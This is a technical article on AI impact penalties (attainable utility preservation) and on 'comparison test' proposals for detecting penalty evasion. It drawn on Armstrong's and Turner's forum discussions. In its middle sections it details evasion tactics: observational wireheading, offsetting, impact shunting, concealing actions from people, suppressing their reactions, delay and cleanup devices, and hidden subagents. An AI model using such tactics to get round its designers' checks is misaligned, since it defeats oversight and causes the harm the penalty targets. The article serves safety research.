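# Detecting penalty evasion by comparing an agent's actions with those of an unconstrained optimizer

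## Agents, goals and penalties

Penalty evasion occurs when an artificial agent lowers a penalty on its behaviour but still causes the harm that the penalty is meant to prevent. The comparison test is a family of proposals for detecting it. Each version compares the agent with an imagined optimizer that has the same goal but no penalty, and flags an action if that optimizer would have no reason to take it. Most of the argument about the test took place in forum posts and comments. The main contributors were Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Alex Turner, then at Oregon State University.

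In *Restrictions that are hard to hack* (2015), Armstrong gives the example of a parent who sends a child off to play, wants quiet and warns that there will be checks. The child knows the parent well enough to predict that the only check will be a brief look at midnight. The child can therefore play quietly all evening, or make as much noise as it likes until 23:59, fall silent for two minutes and then start again. The parent sees the same thing either way. Armstrong describes the steady quiet as obeying the spirit of the law and the two-minute silence as obeying its letter.

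Without the midnight check, playing quietly would still be a sensible way to spend the evening, but the two-minute silence would be pointless. The comparison test tries to turn this observation into a rule that a machine could apply.

### The terms

In this literature, an agent is a system that repeatedly chooses an action and then receives an observation of the world. Examples include a cleaning robot and a language model that issues commands to a computer. The agent's history is the record of its actions and observations so far. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent might take next. The agent's model of the world assigns probabilities to what it would observe if it followed a given plan.

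Inaction is a designated "do nothing" action that designers measure all other actions against. They have to choose it with some care. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that if a robot is carrying a heavy box, suddenly stopping may not be passive at all.

The agent's goal is a utility function, $u_A$, that gives every possible history a score from 0 to 1. The agent plans and collects its score over a fixed period called an epoch, which Turner imagined as about a hundred years. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every history, and a policy is optimal for a goal if no other policy has a higher expected score. The unconstrained optimizer is an imagined agent that follows an optimal policy for $u_A$ with no penalty subtracted.

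### Why designers subtract a penalty

Suppose a designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. Amodei and colleagues expect the robot to knock the vase over, because the reward depends only on the box. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. When a goal covers only one aspect of the world, an agent that optimizes it may cause major disruption to the rest for a tiny advantage.

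*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) puts this in mathematical form. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, all of which compete for limited resources, and the agent's goal includes only some of them. The paper proves that if the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the agent could raise its score by lowering an omitted attribute a little and using the freed resources to increase one that its goal includes, so the state would not be final.

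Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but can include only two of these in the goal. Whichever two the designer picks, overall utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. This result depends on the assumption that the attributes compete. When they do, more optimization eventually lowers overall utility, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell take as support for methods that limit an agent's impact.

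The usual way to limit impact is subtraction. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the agent's overall utility as

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ is the goal, $R$ is a penalty that grows with the agent's effect on the world, and $\mu$ sets how much the penalty counts. Their examples of goals include "make paperclips" and "filter spam". A very powerful agent could satisfy the second by shutting down the internet. With a working penalty, it would filter a few more messages and otherwise leave things alone.

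The weight $\mu$ has to discourage needless side effects without preventing useful work. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) illustrates this balance with two examples. The penalty should outweigh the small gain an agent gets from walking through a vase to save a few steps, but not the gain from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

A penalty on an agent's effects also needs a baseline to measure them against. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes in its review of this work that designers often use what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein instead compare the world with one in which the AI was never turned on.

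Because the agent maximizes $U$, which subtracts the penalty term from the goal term, it benefits as much from cutting the penalty term by 0.1 as from gaining 0.1 on the goal, however it makes the cut. It can do less damage, as the designer hoped, or it can make the same damage register as less. A more capable agent is better at finding ways to do both.

Recent training experiments show that agents readily learn to minimize a penalty. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language-model agents with a reward for finishing a task and a penalty for forbidden steps. When they removed the reward and kept the penalty, task success fell to zero in every run, because the easiest way to avoid forbidden steps is to take no steps. They call this the inaction trap.

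With the reward restored, the penalty cut a small model's violations on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 3.71 per episode to 0.66. The model's success rate stayed at roughly one task in ten, and it issued about three times as many productive commands. Li and Shi penalized specific acts that a program can recognize, such as a command that deletes files, and they advise designers to choose targets that are hard to game. "Effects on the world" is a much vaguer target, and the agent's own model has to estimate those effects.

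### Attainable utility and the AUP penalty

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner proposed in 2018, measures effects by how they change the agent's abilities. The attainable utility of a goal is how well an agent could achieve that goal from now on if it acted optimally. Turner compared it to the additional dollars someone could make within a year by acting optimally, as distinct from the dollars they already have. In symbols, $Q_u(a)$ is the expected score on goal $u$ if the agent takes action $a$ now and then acts optimally for $u$ over a set number of further steps.

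An action can change the attainable utility of goals that the agent does not have. For example, an agent that can move one point per turn along a row of four points, A, B, C and D, can get from C to D in one move. If it moves from C to B instead, D is two moves away, so the goal "be at D after the next move" goes from fully attainable to unattainable, even if the agent had no interest in D.

The AUP penalty adds up such changes over a set of goals:

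$$\text{Penalty}(a) = \sum_{u} w_u \,\bigl|\,Q_u(\text{inaction}) - Q_u(a)\,\bigr|$$

Each goal $u$ in the set has a weight $w_u$. In the theoretical version, the set contains every goal that a computer could evaluate, and goals with shorter descriptions get more weight. A usable version needs a short list of goals. Turner expected the choice of goals to matter less than it might seem, because an action that gains or loses power changes how well the agent could achieve nearly all of them.

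The bars in the formula stand for absolute value, so the agent is penalized for gaining ability as well as for losing it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) explain why in *Conservative Agency*. If people were about to switch an agent off, it could hide in the factory to keep abilities it would otherwise lose, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding.

Turner applied the penalty to each action in turn. If an agent plans to open a door, walk across a room and sit down, the penalty for walking compares what happens if it opens the door and then does nothing with what happens if it opens the door, walks across the room and then does nothing. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero because it is compared with itself. Turner proved that an action that changes how attainable the agent's own goal is must also change how attainable at least one other goal is, so useful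 actions are penalized.

The raw sum has no natural unit, and Turner supplied one with a small reference action. The agent has a device that makes a single paperclip on command, and the penalty for using the device counts as one impact unit. The designer then chooses a number $N$, and the impact budget is $N$ of these units. The agent's score for a plan becomes

$$u'_A = u_A - \sum_{\text{actions } a} \frac{\text{Penalty}(a)}{N \times \text{impact unit}}$$

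Turner advised starting with a small $N$, raising it slowly, and stopping as soon as the agent became useful. Another clause carries past penalties forward within the epoch. Without it, an agent that repeatedly had bad luck with a mildly penalized button could keep pressing it, because earlier penalties would not count against each new plan.

Because $u_A$ ranges from 0 to 1, the agent will never choose an action with a scaled penalty above 1. Such an action scores below 0 even if it fully achieves the goal, whereas doing nothing incurs no penalty and so scores at least 0. A designer can therefore forbid an action by assigning it a penalty of 1.01, which leaves a score of only −0.01 even for complete success.

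Turner used the device in several places. Any action that the agent expects to increase the impact unit, and so loosen its own budget, receives a penalty of 1.01. If the impact unit is zero, which would make the division undefined, every action except inaction receives the same penalty. Turner's versions of the comparison test also penalize the actions they flag in this way. These penalties work only if the goal has an upper bound. Armstrong and Levinstein bounded their $u$ for a similar reason, since otherwise a large enough gain on the goal could outweigh any amount of impact.

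A follow-up post, *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, introduced a simplified formalization. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues divide the summed changes by the agent's total attainable utility under inaction and multiply by a number $\lambda$ that the designer sets. In most of their small test worlds, reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, which removes the agent's ability to do anything else. The scaled penalty for finishing is then exactly $\lambda$ and the net reward is $1 - \lambda$, so the agent never finishes if $\lambda$ is above 1, the same threshold as before.

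### The paint example

Turner worked through the 2018 formula for an agent in a room with a few squares. The agent stands next to a bucket of red paint and a one-way door into a closet. It can do nothing, knock over the bucket (which paints the neighbouring square) or enter the closet. Its goal is to have that square painted.

The penalty covers four goals with a weight of 1/4 each: the square is painted, the square is unpainted, the agent is in the closet, and the agent is outside it. Each is worth 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. These are their attainable utilities after each possible first action:

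| Goal | After inaction | After painting | After entering the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Square unpainted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent in the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent outside the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After inaction, every goal is still possible. Painting rules out one goal, an unpainted square, so its penalty is 1/4. With $N = 1$ and an impact unit of 0.5, the scaled penalty is 1/4 ÷ 0.5 = 1/2. The painted square earns 1 on the agent's goal, so the final score is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

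Entering the closet rules out two goals, being outside and reaching the bucket. The penalty is 1/2, or 1 after scaling, and the action earns nothing toward the goal, so it scores −1. Inaction scores 0. The agent paints the square and then does nothing, because no further action would raise its score.

An unconstrained optimizer with the same goal would also knock over the bucket, and it would have no use for the closet either. In this room the penalty gives the agent no reason to do anything strange. But suppose the room also had a lever (not in Turner's version) whose only effect is to make the penalty for painting zero, and that pulling it carried a scaled penalty of 0.1. Pulling the lever wouldn't make the square any redder, but the AUP agent would pull it before painting because doing so scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, compared with 0.5 for painting alone.

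The unconstrained optimizer would gain nothing from pulling the lever, because it has no penalty to lower. In a real plan, however, the actions that serve only to lower the penalty are not labelled. Someone who wants to rely on the penalty has to examine everything the agent does and work out which actions serve its goal and which only lower the penalty.

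## How an agent can lower its penalty without doing less

The paint room example includes a lever for convenience. An agent in a richer world would have to find or build something with the same effect. Turner listed several ways to do this when proposing AUP in 2018, and expected that there were others. Armstrong and a forum commenter called ofer soon described more.

Several of these tactics depend on how AUP calculates its penalty. Turner computed two penalties for each action and applied the larger one. Both depend on predictions about things the agent will probably never do. The immediate penalty measures the change in what the agent could achieve if it began pursuing each goal right after the action. It covers effects that fade while the agent waits, such as a temporary improvement to its own abilities. The long-term penalty assumes that the agent does nothing for the rest of its plan,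 which can run to the end of the epoch, before it begins pursuing each goal. This covers effects that take time to develop.

### The tactics on Turner's list

"Wireheading" means tampering with a measure of success instead of succeeding. In observational wireheading, the agent builds a device that controls what the agent sees. The device detects which goal the agent is pursuing and displays observations that suit that goal.

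Suppose such an agent turns a city into a paperclip factory. It can no longer do most of the other things it could have done there, so the penalty should be large. But an AUP goal scores histories of actions and observations, not the world itself. If the agent switched to the goal "see a city park", the device would show it a park for exactly as long as it could have seen a real one after doing nothing. The change in attainable utility is then zero for that goal and every other goal the device can handle, even though the factory keeps running. Daniel Demski proposed this scheme in summer 2018, when Turner visited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit.

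An agent can offset an effect by cancelling it afterwards so that the penalty doesn't count it. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. A penalty that compares the present world with one in which the robot did nothing counts the intact vase as an effect. Once the robot has its reward, it can smash the vase to make the two worlds match again.

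AUP rules this out because no action's penalty can be negative. Smashing the vase therefore adds a penalty and does not cancel the one for the rescue. Turner proved that adding an action to the end of a plan never lowers the plan's total penalty.

That proof does not cover offsetting in advance, which Turner called ex ante offsetting. The penalty for an action depends on the situation in which the agent takes it, and the agent's earlier actions help create that situation. For example, pulling the lever adds a small penalty but removes the larger one for painting. In Turner's own example, an agent has a plan that scores well on its goal, but it predicts that people would react in a way that has large effects, which the penalty would include. The agent can accept that penalty, or it can first take steps to soften the reaction.

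An agent can also delay an effect until the penalty calculation no longer covers it, a tactic Turner called impact shunting. The attainable utility calculation covers only a set number of future steps, and the running total of past penalties resets when an epoch ends. A paperclip factory, for example, could store its waste in tanks that will leak only after the last step covered, so the paperclips would count toward its goal without the leak adding to its penalty. More crudely, an agent could wait to act until near the end of an epoch, when the calculation covers less of an action's long-term effect. Turner left open how far AUP agents would do this.

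The last two tactics on the list, concealment and clinginess, depend on how people react to the agent. An AUP agent scores zero on every goal after shutdown, so a change in the probability of shutdown changes all its attainable utilities. In one of Turner's examples, the agent has three equally weighted goals, each fully attainable, with $N = 1$ and an impact unit of 0.5. If an action made people five percentage points more likely to switch this agent off, each attainable utility would fall by 0.05, and the scaled penalty would be 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1.

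Turner welcomed this effect because it gives the agent a reason to avoid actions that people disapprove of. It also gives the agent a reason to hide them. Turner acknowledged that an AUP agent would cause small harmful effects only if it was practically sure that nobody would find out.

A clingy agent interferes with people to stop them from reacting. Any penalty on change, whoever causes it, encourages this because people change things all the time. AUP encourages it less because its baseline is updated as events unfold, so it doesn't penalize the agent for what people would have done anyway. But it does penalize the agent for people's reactions to its own plan, since those wouldn't happen if it did nothing, so the agent still has a reason to suppress them.

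### Armstrong's hidden subagent

In September 2018, Armstrong worked out a version of observational wireheading in mathematical detail. On its first turn, the agent can do nothing, take a harmless action, or take a drastic one. The harmless action differs from inaction only in its label. The drastic action creates a subagent, a second agent that acts on the first one's behalf. The subagent ensures that the original agent receives the same observations it would have received after doing nothing and, within that constraint, maximizes $u_A$.

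The original agent therefore expects the same observations after either action, and the two histories differ only in the label of the first action. Armstrong used this symmetry to show that the two actions carry about the same penalty.

Take any goal $u$ in the penalty set. Let $u^*$ be the goal that scores each history as $u$ would if the labels "drastic" and "harmless" traded places on the first turn. The set in the theoretical version of AUP is broad enough to contain $u^*$ as well. The two goals have descriptions of nearly the same length, which gives them nearly the same weight. Because the observations are equally likely after either action,

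$$Q_u(\text{drastic}) = Q_{u^*}(\text{harmless}).$$

Trading the labels makes no difference to a history that begins with inaction, so $Q_u(\text{inaction}) = Q_{u^*}(\text{inaction})$. It follows that

$$\bigl|Q_u(\text{inaction}) - Q_u(\text{drastic})\bigr| = \bigl|Q_{u^*}(\text{inaction}) - Q_{u^*}(\text{harmless})\bigr|.$$

Every term in the drastic action's penalty thus has a matching term in the harmless action's penalty, with the same size and almost the same weight. If the drastic action makes some goal much easier to achieve, the harmless action makes an almost equally simple goal easier by the same amount. Summed over all goals, the two penalties are about equal.

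The agent still prefers the drastic action because its history includes its own actions. Suppose $u_A$ is the agent's best guess about the number of paperclips in the world. If the history begins with the drastic action, this guess will be high, whatever the agent observes later.

Armstrong thought the penalty would work again if its goals measured large effects on the world instead of formal properties of histories. Someone would then have to choose a thorough enough set of important variables, as in Armstrong's earlier proposal, "twenty billion questions". Turner had hoped to avoid choosing such a set. Turner replied that the construction was the observational wireheading already listed, and that an agent would need many separate actions to set it up.

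Armstrong also found the opposite error, in which the penalty is too high. Suppose the agent can switch on a scrambler that rearranges its actions, in a way it can predict, before they reach the outside world. The agent loses nothing, because it can compensate by choosing different actions. Switching on the scrambler still carries a large penalty, because the action labelled "do nothing" now does something. Armstrong conceded that this error was unlikely to cause bad behaviour, except perhaps if someone blackmailed the agent by threatening it with a penalty.

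### ofer's delay device and cleanup device

In the comments on Turner's proposal, ofer described two devices that exploit the pauses the AUP calculation inserts into the agent's plan, without changing the agent's observations.

Suppose an agent can seize control of its surroundings in 100 steps, and that control is so useful that an optimizer of any goal would seize it first. Each step of this plan normally brings every goal closer than a step of inaction would, and AUP penalizes the difference. To lower this penalty, the agent first builds a device that monitors its next 100 steps. If the agent acts at every one of them, the device delays it by one step.

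If the agent carries on at step 40, the plan takes 100 steps and the device adds a one-step delay, so the agent has control after 101 steps. If it does nothing at step 40 and then resumes, it completes the plan one step late but the device adds no delay, so it again has control after 101 steps. Every goal is equally attainable either way, so the immediate penalty is zero. The same comparison holds at each of the other 99 steps, and the agent takes control with only one step's delay.

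Turner agreed that the device would avoid the immediate penalty, but not the long-term one. In the long-term calculation, the agent sits idle after each action until the end of the epoch. Pausing at almost any point in the plan prevents the delay, so the device doesn't affect the comparison. An agent that completes 40 steps before going idle is closer to control than one that completes 39, and AUP penalizes that difference.

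Building the device also carries an ordinary penalty, because it makes every goal take one step longer to achieve. Turner considered this as bad as moving one step closer to every goal. Turner also described a variant that delays the agent only 99% of the time. Each step of the plan then brings control slightly closer on average, so it has a small immediate penalty. For a 100-step plan, the total penalty, including the one for building the device, is 100 × 0.01 + 0.99 = 1.99 times the penalty for a single step, compared with 100 times without the device.

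To get past the long-term penalty, ofer proposed a cleanup device. If the agent falls idle for the rest of the epoch, the device undoes whatever effects the agent has had since building it. The agent never falls idle, so the device never has to clean anything up. But the long-term penalty is calculated as if the agent fell idle after each action. In every comparison, the device therefore undoes the agent's work, leaving only the effects the device can't reverse to be penalized. An agent could build both devices to reduce both penalties.

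Turner objected that cleaning up uses energy and is itself an effect on the world, so making a paperclip and then destroying it has more impact than just making it. A machine that could reverse a seizure of power would also be useful for almost any goal, so building it should carry a heavy penalty. Turner added that the penalty depends on the size of the impact unit. Making one paperclip does not set every other goal back by a full step, so an action that did set them back that far would use up a large part of the budget.

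In reply, ofer suggested that the device could recover the energy by saving resources that people would otherwise have wasted before the end of the epoch. The agent could design it to self-destruct if anyone used it for another purpose, so that it would not add to the agent's power. Building it might be as simple as copying the agent with a different goal. Ordinary work also takes time. A paperclip robot that moves its arm one centimetre to the left uses a step it could have used for something else, and it wasn't clear to ofer why a step used on the device should set other goals back any further than that.

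Neither of them calculated the total penalty the cleanup device would add. The device would probably add some, for the reasons Turner gave. But the agent still benefits if the device removes more penalty than it adds, and nothing in the exchange rules that out.

### Subagents and the inaction baseline

Armstrong returned to subagents in 2020 with small examples. In *Appendix* (2020), a robot stands in a very long corridor, and its goal is to press a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters. If the robot reaches one, it can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

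The penalty is meant to prevent that by tracking one other goal, standing on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. This goal is more attainable the closer the robot is to a teleporter, because it could reach the red button sooner. The robot starts two moves from a teleporter. By zigzagging, it can keep exactly that distance from the nearest teleporter all the way down the corridor, so it reaches the blue button without a penalty and without gaining power.

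Armstrong then places the parts of a subagent next to the robot. The robot can assemble them without moving closer to or further from a teleporter. While it does so, its fastest route to the red button is still to walk to the teleporter, so the attainability of that goal doesn't change and the robot incurs no penalty. It then does nothing forever, which AUP doesn't penalize.

The subagent, meanwhile, walks to the teleporter and teleports to the blue button. This plan is worthwhile for the robot if walking down the corridor would take three turns longer than building the subagent. Any robot on the button satisfies the goal. Armstrong noted in reply to a question that if the original robot itself had to be there, the subagent could carry it.

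A designer could try a stricter baseline that compares the present world with one in which the agent has done nothing since the start. Armstrong examined this in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), using a grid in which the agent begins eight moves from the red button. The penalty discourages the short route to the blue button because it passes closer to the red one, so the agent takes a detour of 28 turns. A subagent can take the short route and arrive in nine turns, so building one is worthwhile if construction takes fewer than 19.

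The subagent can walk past the red button because the penalty depends on how soon the original agent could get a robot onto it, and the original agent is still eight moves away. The agent has to give up some control over the subagent, though. If the subagent would obey an order to go south, the agent could have a robot on the red button in one turn, and the penalty would apply. The subagent also has to stay off the red button, but it can become more able to reach it, which the original agent was not allowed to do.

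A loss of power is harder to hide from the penalty than a gain. In another version of the grid, the agent has to give its own legs to the subagent and can then no longer reach the red button. AUP penalizes the agent for losing that ability unless the subagent will still carry out its orders. Armstrong concluded that a subagent lets an agent become stronger than the penalty allows, but not weaker. This loophole is a bigger problem for AUP than for relative reachability, the 2018 penalty with the vase and omelette examples, because AUP was meant to limit gains in power, while relative reachability penalizes only the loss of options.

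*In theory* (2020) gives the general argument. Suppose a subagent could either help the original agent with a penalized goal or hinder it. Some policy between the two leaves that goal exactly as attainable as in the baseline, and the agent can program the subagent to follow that policy. A long list of penalized goals makes such a policy harder to find. But almost any useful action carries some penalty, so the agent gains even if the subagent only reduces the penalty. Armstrong suggested in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020) that creating a subagent might carry a lower penalty than almost anything else the agent could do, apart from doing nothing forever.

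One remedy would be to count a subagent's abilities as the agent's own. That requires defining a subagent, which Armstrong suspected nobody could do. An agent could get the same result by rolling a boulder toward the blue button, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could do if it pursued another goal.

The agent may not need a helper. If it disables its own ability to turn while walking, it can no longer turn aside to the red button, so it can take the short route itself. Armstrong argued more generally that AUP measures what an agent could do in future, so an agent can lower its penalty by restricting its own future actions. In a comment on *Appendix*, Turner called the mismatch between measured and actual power "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement", but still expected a robust definition of an agent's power to be possible.

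### Which tactics need an action with no other use

When a tactic requires an action that does nothing for the goal, the comparison test has a clear action to flag. Building either of ofer's devices is such an action. The delay device postpones every goal by a step, including $u_A$, and the cleanup device takes time and materials to build but never has to clean anything up. An agent with no penalty to lower would also gain nothing from the false display in observational wireheading or from disabling its own ability to turn.

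Managing people's reactions is different because it can protect the agent's goal as well as lower its penalty. If people would shut the agent down on discovering its plan, an unconstrained optimizer would have the same reason to hide the plan. Some offsetting in advance also serves both purposes, such as calming people who might otherwise interfere. An agent that delays an effect may need to build something for the purpose, like the tanks, but an agent that waits for the last years of an epoch takes no extra action.

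A subagent that pursues $u_A$ is useful for $u_A$, and an unconstrained optimizer might well build one. The optimizer would have no reason to give the subagent the features that lower the penalty, such as feeding its maker unchanged observations or ignoring its maker's orders. But those features are part of the subagent's design, so someone who treats "build a subagent" as one action will find that the action helps the goal. In the corridor, an unconstrained optimizer would walk two moves to the teleporter instead of building a subagent. The robot that builds one there does nothing afterward, and Turner's versions of the test never flag inaction.

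## Three versions of the comparison test

Armstrong turned the comparison into an explicit procedure in 2015, and Turner proposed two more in 2018. Armstrong's version tests an AI's goal and starting information, while Turner's rules test one action at a time and add to the AUP penalty.

### Armstrong's test for the spirit of a restriction

Armstrong's version came out of a two-day solitary retreat spent thinking of ways to control AI. *New(ish) AI control ideas* (Armstrong, 2015) begins with a list of stock objections that can defeat almost any such idea. One is that adding restrictions encourages an AI to hack them, not obey them. Armstrong wanted to answer this objection by defining obedience, on the principle that designers have to define and code whatever they want from an AI and can't expect to get it without doing so.

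The definition in *Restrictions that are hard to hack* starts from what an onlooker could learn by watching the child. They would learn almost nothing if the child were steadily quiet. But if the child were noisy all evening except for two minutes around midnight, they would learn that something unusual happens then and that noise at that time would probably bring a punishment.

Armstrong thought restricting behaviour directly was unpromising, because a smart AI could behave in whatever way would fool its overseers. The proposal restricts motives instead. Agent A has a goal $u$ and the job of creating agent B. A chooses B's goal, $v$, and the evidence $E$ that B starts with. B then acts in the world and receives further evidence $F$, which A can predict and perhaps limit. B also has to pass a restriction $R$, such as the parent's check, before it can do anything of consequence.

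B obeys the spirit of $R$ if it meets three conditions:

1. B does not trigger $R$. In the example, the parent hears no noise.
2. $E$, $F$ and $v$ would be much the same if $R$ were absent or slightly different, and B would expect about the same utility.
3. Someone who knew $E$, $F$, $v$ and B's design would find it very hard to work out what $R$ is.

The procedure therefore takes a restriction and a proposed agent, including the agent's goal and evidence. It compares that agent with the one A would have built under no restriction or under a slightly different restriction. It rejects the proposed agent if the two agents differ noticeably, if the proposed agent's setup reveals the restriction, or if the proposed agent breaks the restriction.

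In the child example, the conditions catch the midnight trick through the evidence rather than the comparison of utilities. Somebody had to tell the child about midnight, and that information would be useless if there were no check. The evening is worth nearly the same with or without the check, because a child who loves noise and knows about the check loses only two minutes of fun to it. The comparison of utilities counts much more heavily against a child who loves noise but honestly keeps quiet all evening, because that child gives up the whole evening's fun. A child who wants to finish a jigsaw puzzle passes easily, because that child is quiet anyway, needs no information about the check and loses nothing to it.

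Armstrong left much of the implementation open. Designers must specify what A would do without $R$, and he suggests using "false miracles", another of his ideas, in which an AI's goal makes it act as if some very unlikely event had happened. To judge how much B reveals about $R$, designers could define a hypothetical smarter AI that searches $E$, $F$ and $v$ for clues. A also needs a useful goal to balance against the conditions. Without one, it could choose an action that reveals nothing about $R$, such as blowing up the planet.

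Even if the method worked perfectly, people would have to choose the restriction with care. If they ask an AI to cure cancer, killing everyone is a simple way to do it, and it satisfies a restriction that nobody should complain about the AI's plans in a hundred years. A restriction that human hearts must keep beating should be harder to exploit, because there are far fewer ways to kill everyone while keeping their hearts beating, and most of those would reveal what the restriction was. Armstrong acknowledged that lobotomized bodies would still satisfy this restriction.

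Commenters focused on the requirement that B should reveal little about $R$. How much an observer learns depends on what the observer thought possible beforehand. Suppose an observer believes that the parent will look in at one of eight equally likely times. A child who falls silent only for the check reveals which time it is, giving the observer $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of information, while a child who is quiet all evening reveals zero bits. If the observer already knew the time, neither child could reveal anything about it.

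One commenter told Armstrong that the proposal therefore needed a probability distribution over possible restrictions, and doubted that supplying one would help. If the only possibilities are that $R$ exists or that it doesn't, the AI has to satisfy $R$ in every case, and the proposal adds nothing to the restriction. The commenter thought that a broader distribution would do no better than an AI that cares about an unknown requirement drawn from that distribution. Armstrong answered that $R$ is fixed, and that the distribution represents the uncertainty of an observer who knows only $E$, $F$, $v$ and B's design.

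Another commenter restated the requirement as a limit on the mutual information between $R$ and what A gives to B, meaning how much can be learned about one from the other. If B's goal can hardly change when $R$ changes, it has to suit many possible restrictions at once. The commenter expected B to satisfy $R$ along with whichever other restrictions are most convenient to satisfy together.

For the child, that would be a good outcome. A commenter recommended something similar, comparing the midnight trick to overfitting, in which a statistical model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. A child who expects a check at midnight should also consider checks at 23:59, 23:58 and so on. The only way to pass all of them is to play quietly the whole time. But the child first has to work out how widely to vary the restriction, and the parent's warning gives little guidance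 because it names no time.

Armstrong later added a counterexample to the post, in which all paperclips must contain gold. One way to obey this restriction without referring to gold is to require every paperclip to have a certain commercial value and let the optimizer discover that gold is the best material. Another is to require the iron to stay unpurified, so that each paperclip contains a few stray gold atoms. Armstrong thought both approaches seemed valid, although they could lead to very different behaviour.

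Whoever wrote the restriction probably intended only one of these results. The conditions can show that an agent has not tailored its behaviour to the restriction's wording, but not that the behaviour serves the restriction's purpose. From this example, Armstrong concluded that the method did not seem to work as stated, or at least could have unexpected results.

In the exchange about distributions, Armstrong called the approach "very wobbly" and no longer thought it had much potential. The list of ideas from the retreat includes a note of "big doubts" about this one, and the note remains in the copy of *New(ish) AI control ideas* that Armstrong moved to a new site in 2017.

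### Turner's strict-improvement rule

Turner's rules still compare the agent with an imagined optimizer that has no penalty, but they don't account for how much the agent's behaviour reveals. They also don't require choosing how widely to vary the penalty, since the optimizer has none.

Both rules appear under the name "intent verification" in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post in which Turner proposed AUP. Turner reasoned that an agent that cares only about its goal has a reason to act only if, by its own model of the world, acting makes the goal more attainable than doing nothing would. If a plan serves only $u_A$, every action in it should therefore contribute to $u_A$, however finely the plan is divided. An action that serves only to lower a penalty does not contribute to it, and Turner suspected that this was the boundary between undesirable offsetting in advance and normal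 planning.

To apply the strict-improvement rule, a program needs the goal, the history so far, the agent's model of the world and the action under consideration. From these it computes how well the agent could still do by the end of the epoch:

$$Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(a) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,u_A(h_{1:T}) \;\big|\; h_{<t},\ \text{action } a \text{ at step } t,\ \text{then policy } \pi\,\bigr]$$

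Here $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the last step of the epoch, $h_{<t}$ is the history so far and $h_{1:T}$ is the complete history of the epoch. The agent takes action $a$ now and then follows a policy $\pi$, which picks each later action based on what has happened by then. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average score over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities in the agent's model, and $\max_{\pi}$ selects the policy with the highest average.

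$Q^{\text{epoch}}$ differs from the attainable utility in the AUP penalty, which covers a set number of steps and mostly leaves out what the agent did earlier. $Q^{\text{epoch}}$ scores the whole epoch, so a paperclip the agent made long ago still counts.

In the formula, the unconstrained optimizer chooses the later actions, so the calculation measures how useful an action would be if that optimizer took over immediately afterwards, whatever the real agent intends to do next. At first, ofer thought the rule required an action to help even if an agent with some unrelated goal took over. Turner explained that the imagined successor pursues $u_A$, and gave the example of making one paperclip now, which leads to more paperclips in the epoch than doing nothing now.

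The program then makes the same calculation for inaction, written $\varnothing$. The rule flags any other action for which

$$Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(a) \le Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(\varnothing).$$

A flagged action receives a penalty of 1.01, which rules out any plan that includes it, so the rule only has to flag one action in a trick to block it. Turner expected each known tactic to involve at least one action that doesn't help the goal, if the actions were small enough.

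The rule compares actions with inaction, not with the best available plan, so an action can pass even if it is far from optimal. Dangerous actions can also pass. For example, seizing power makes almost any goal more attainable, and an unconstrained optimizer would readily do it. Turner relied on the AUP penalty to discourage such actions, and the rule is meant only to stop the agent from weakening that penalty.

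The rule can catch something the penalty misses, as in Turner's example of an exotic self-improvement. AUP normally penalizes self-improvement. But an improvement that worked only while the agent was maximizing its goal minus the penalty would be useless for every goal in the penalty set, so it could escape both the immediate and the long-term penalty. The unconstrained optimizer maximizes $u_A$ alone and couldn't use the improvement either, so Turner expected the improvement to fail intent verification.

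That leaves harmful actions that help the goal and carry little penalty. Turner listed this as an open question, but thought a normal plan for maximizing $u_A$ was unlikely to happen to evade the penalty too. This is reasonable for an optimizer with no penalty to evade. It is less reassuring for the strict-improvement rule, because a penalized agent can search through every action that passes the rule, including tricks that help the goal only slightly.

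Turner relied heavily on intent verification, crediting it with keeping the agent from offsetting in advance and removing much of its reason to interfere with people. Turner also left another safeguard out of the post because intent verification seemed to make it unnecessary. Turner considered intent verification the most likely route to a conclusive argument that AUP avoids the usual failures of impact penalties, but the post doesn't contain that argument. It proves several results about the penalty but none about intent verification, and Turner described the hoped-for benefits as speculation.

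Turner also conceded that the strict-improvement rule might be too strict, but called this "preferable to being too lax". A rule that blocks too much leaves the designer with an agent that does little, rather than a powerful one that may have no effective penalty.

### Turner's greedy rule

The strict-improvement rule assumes that a program can examine small actions separately. If the smallest available action is something like "go to the store and buy food", the agent could include an evasive step, and the errand as a whole would still help the goal. Turner suggested a tighter rule for this case.

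The greedy rule needs the same information as the strict-improvement rule, but a program has to calculate $Q^{\text{epoch}}$ for every available action. It finds the highest value and flags everything except inaction and the action, or tied actions, with that value:

$$a \text{ is allowed only if } a = \varnothing \ \text{ or } \ Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(a) = \max_{a'} Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(a').$$

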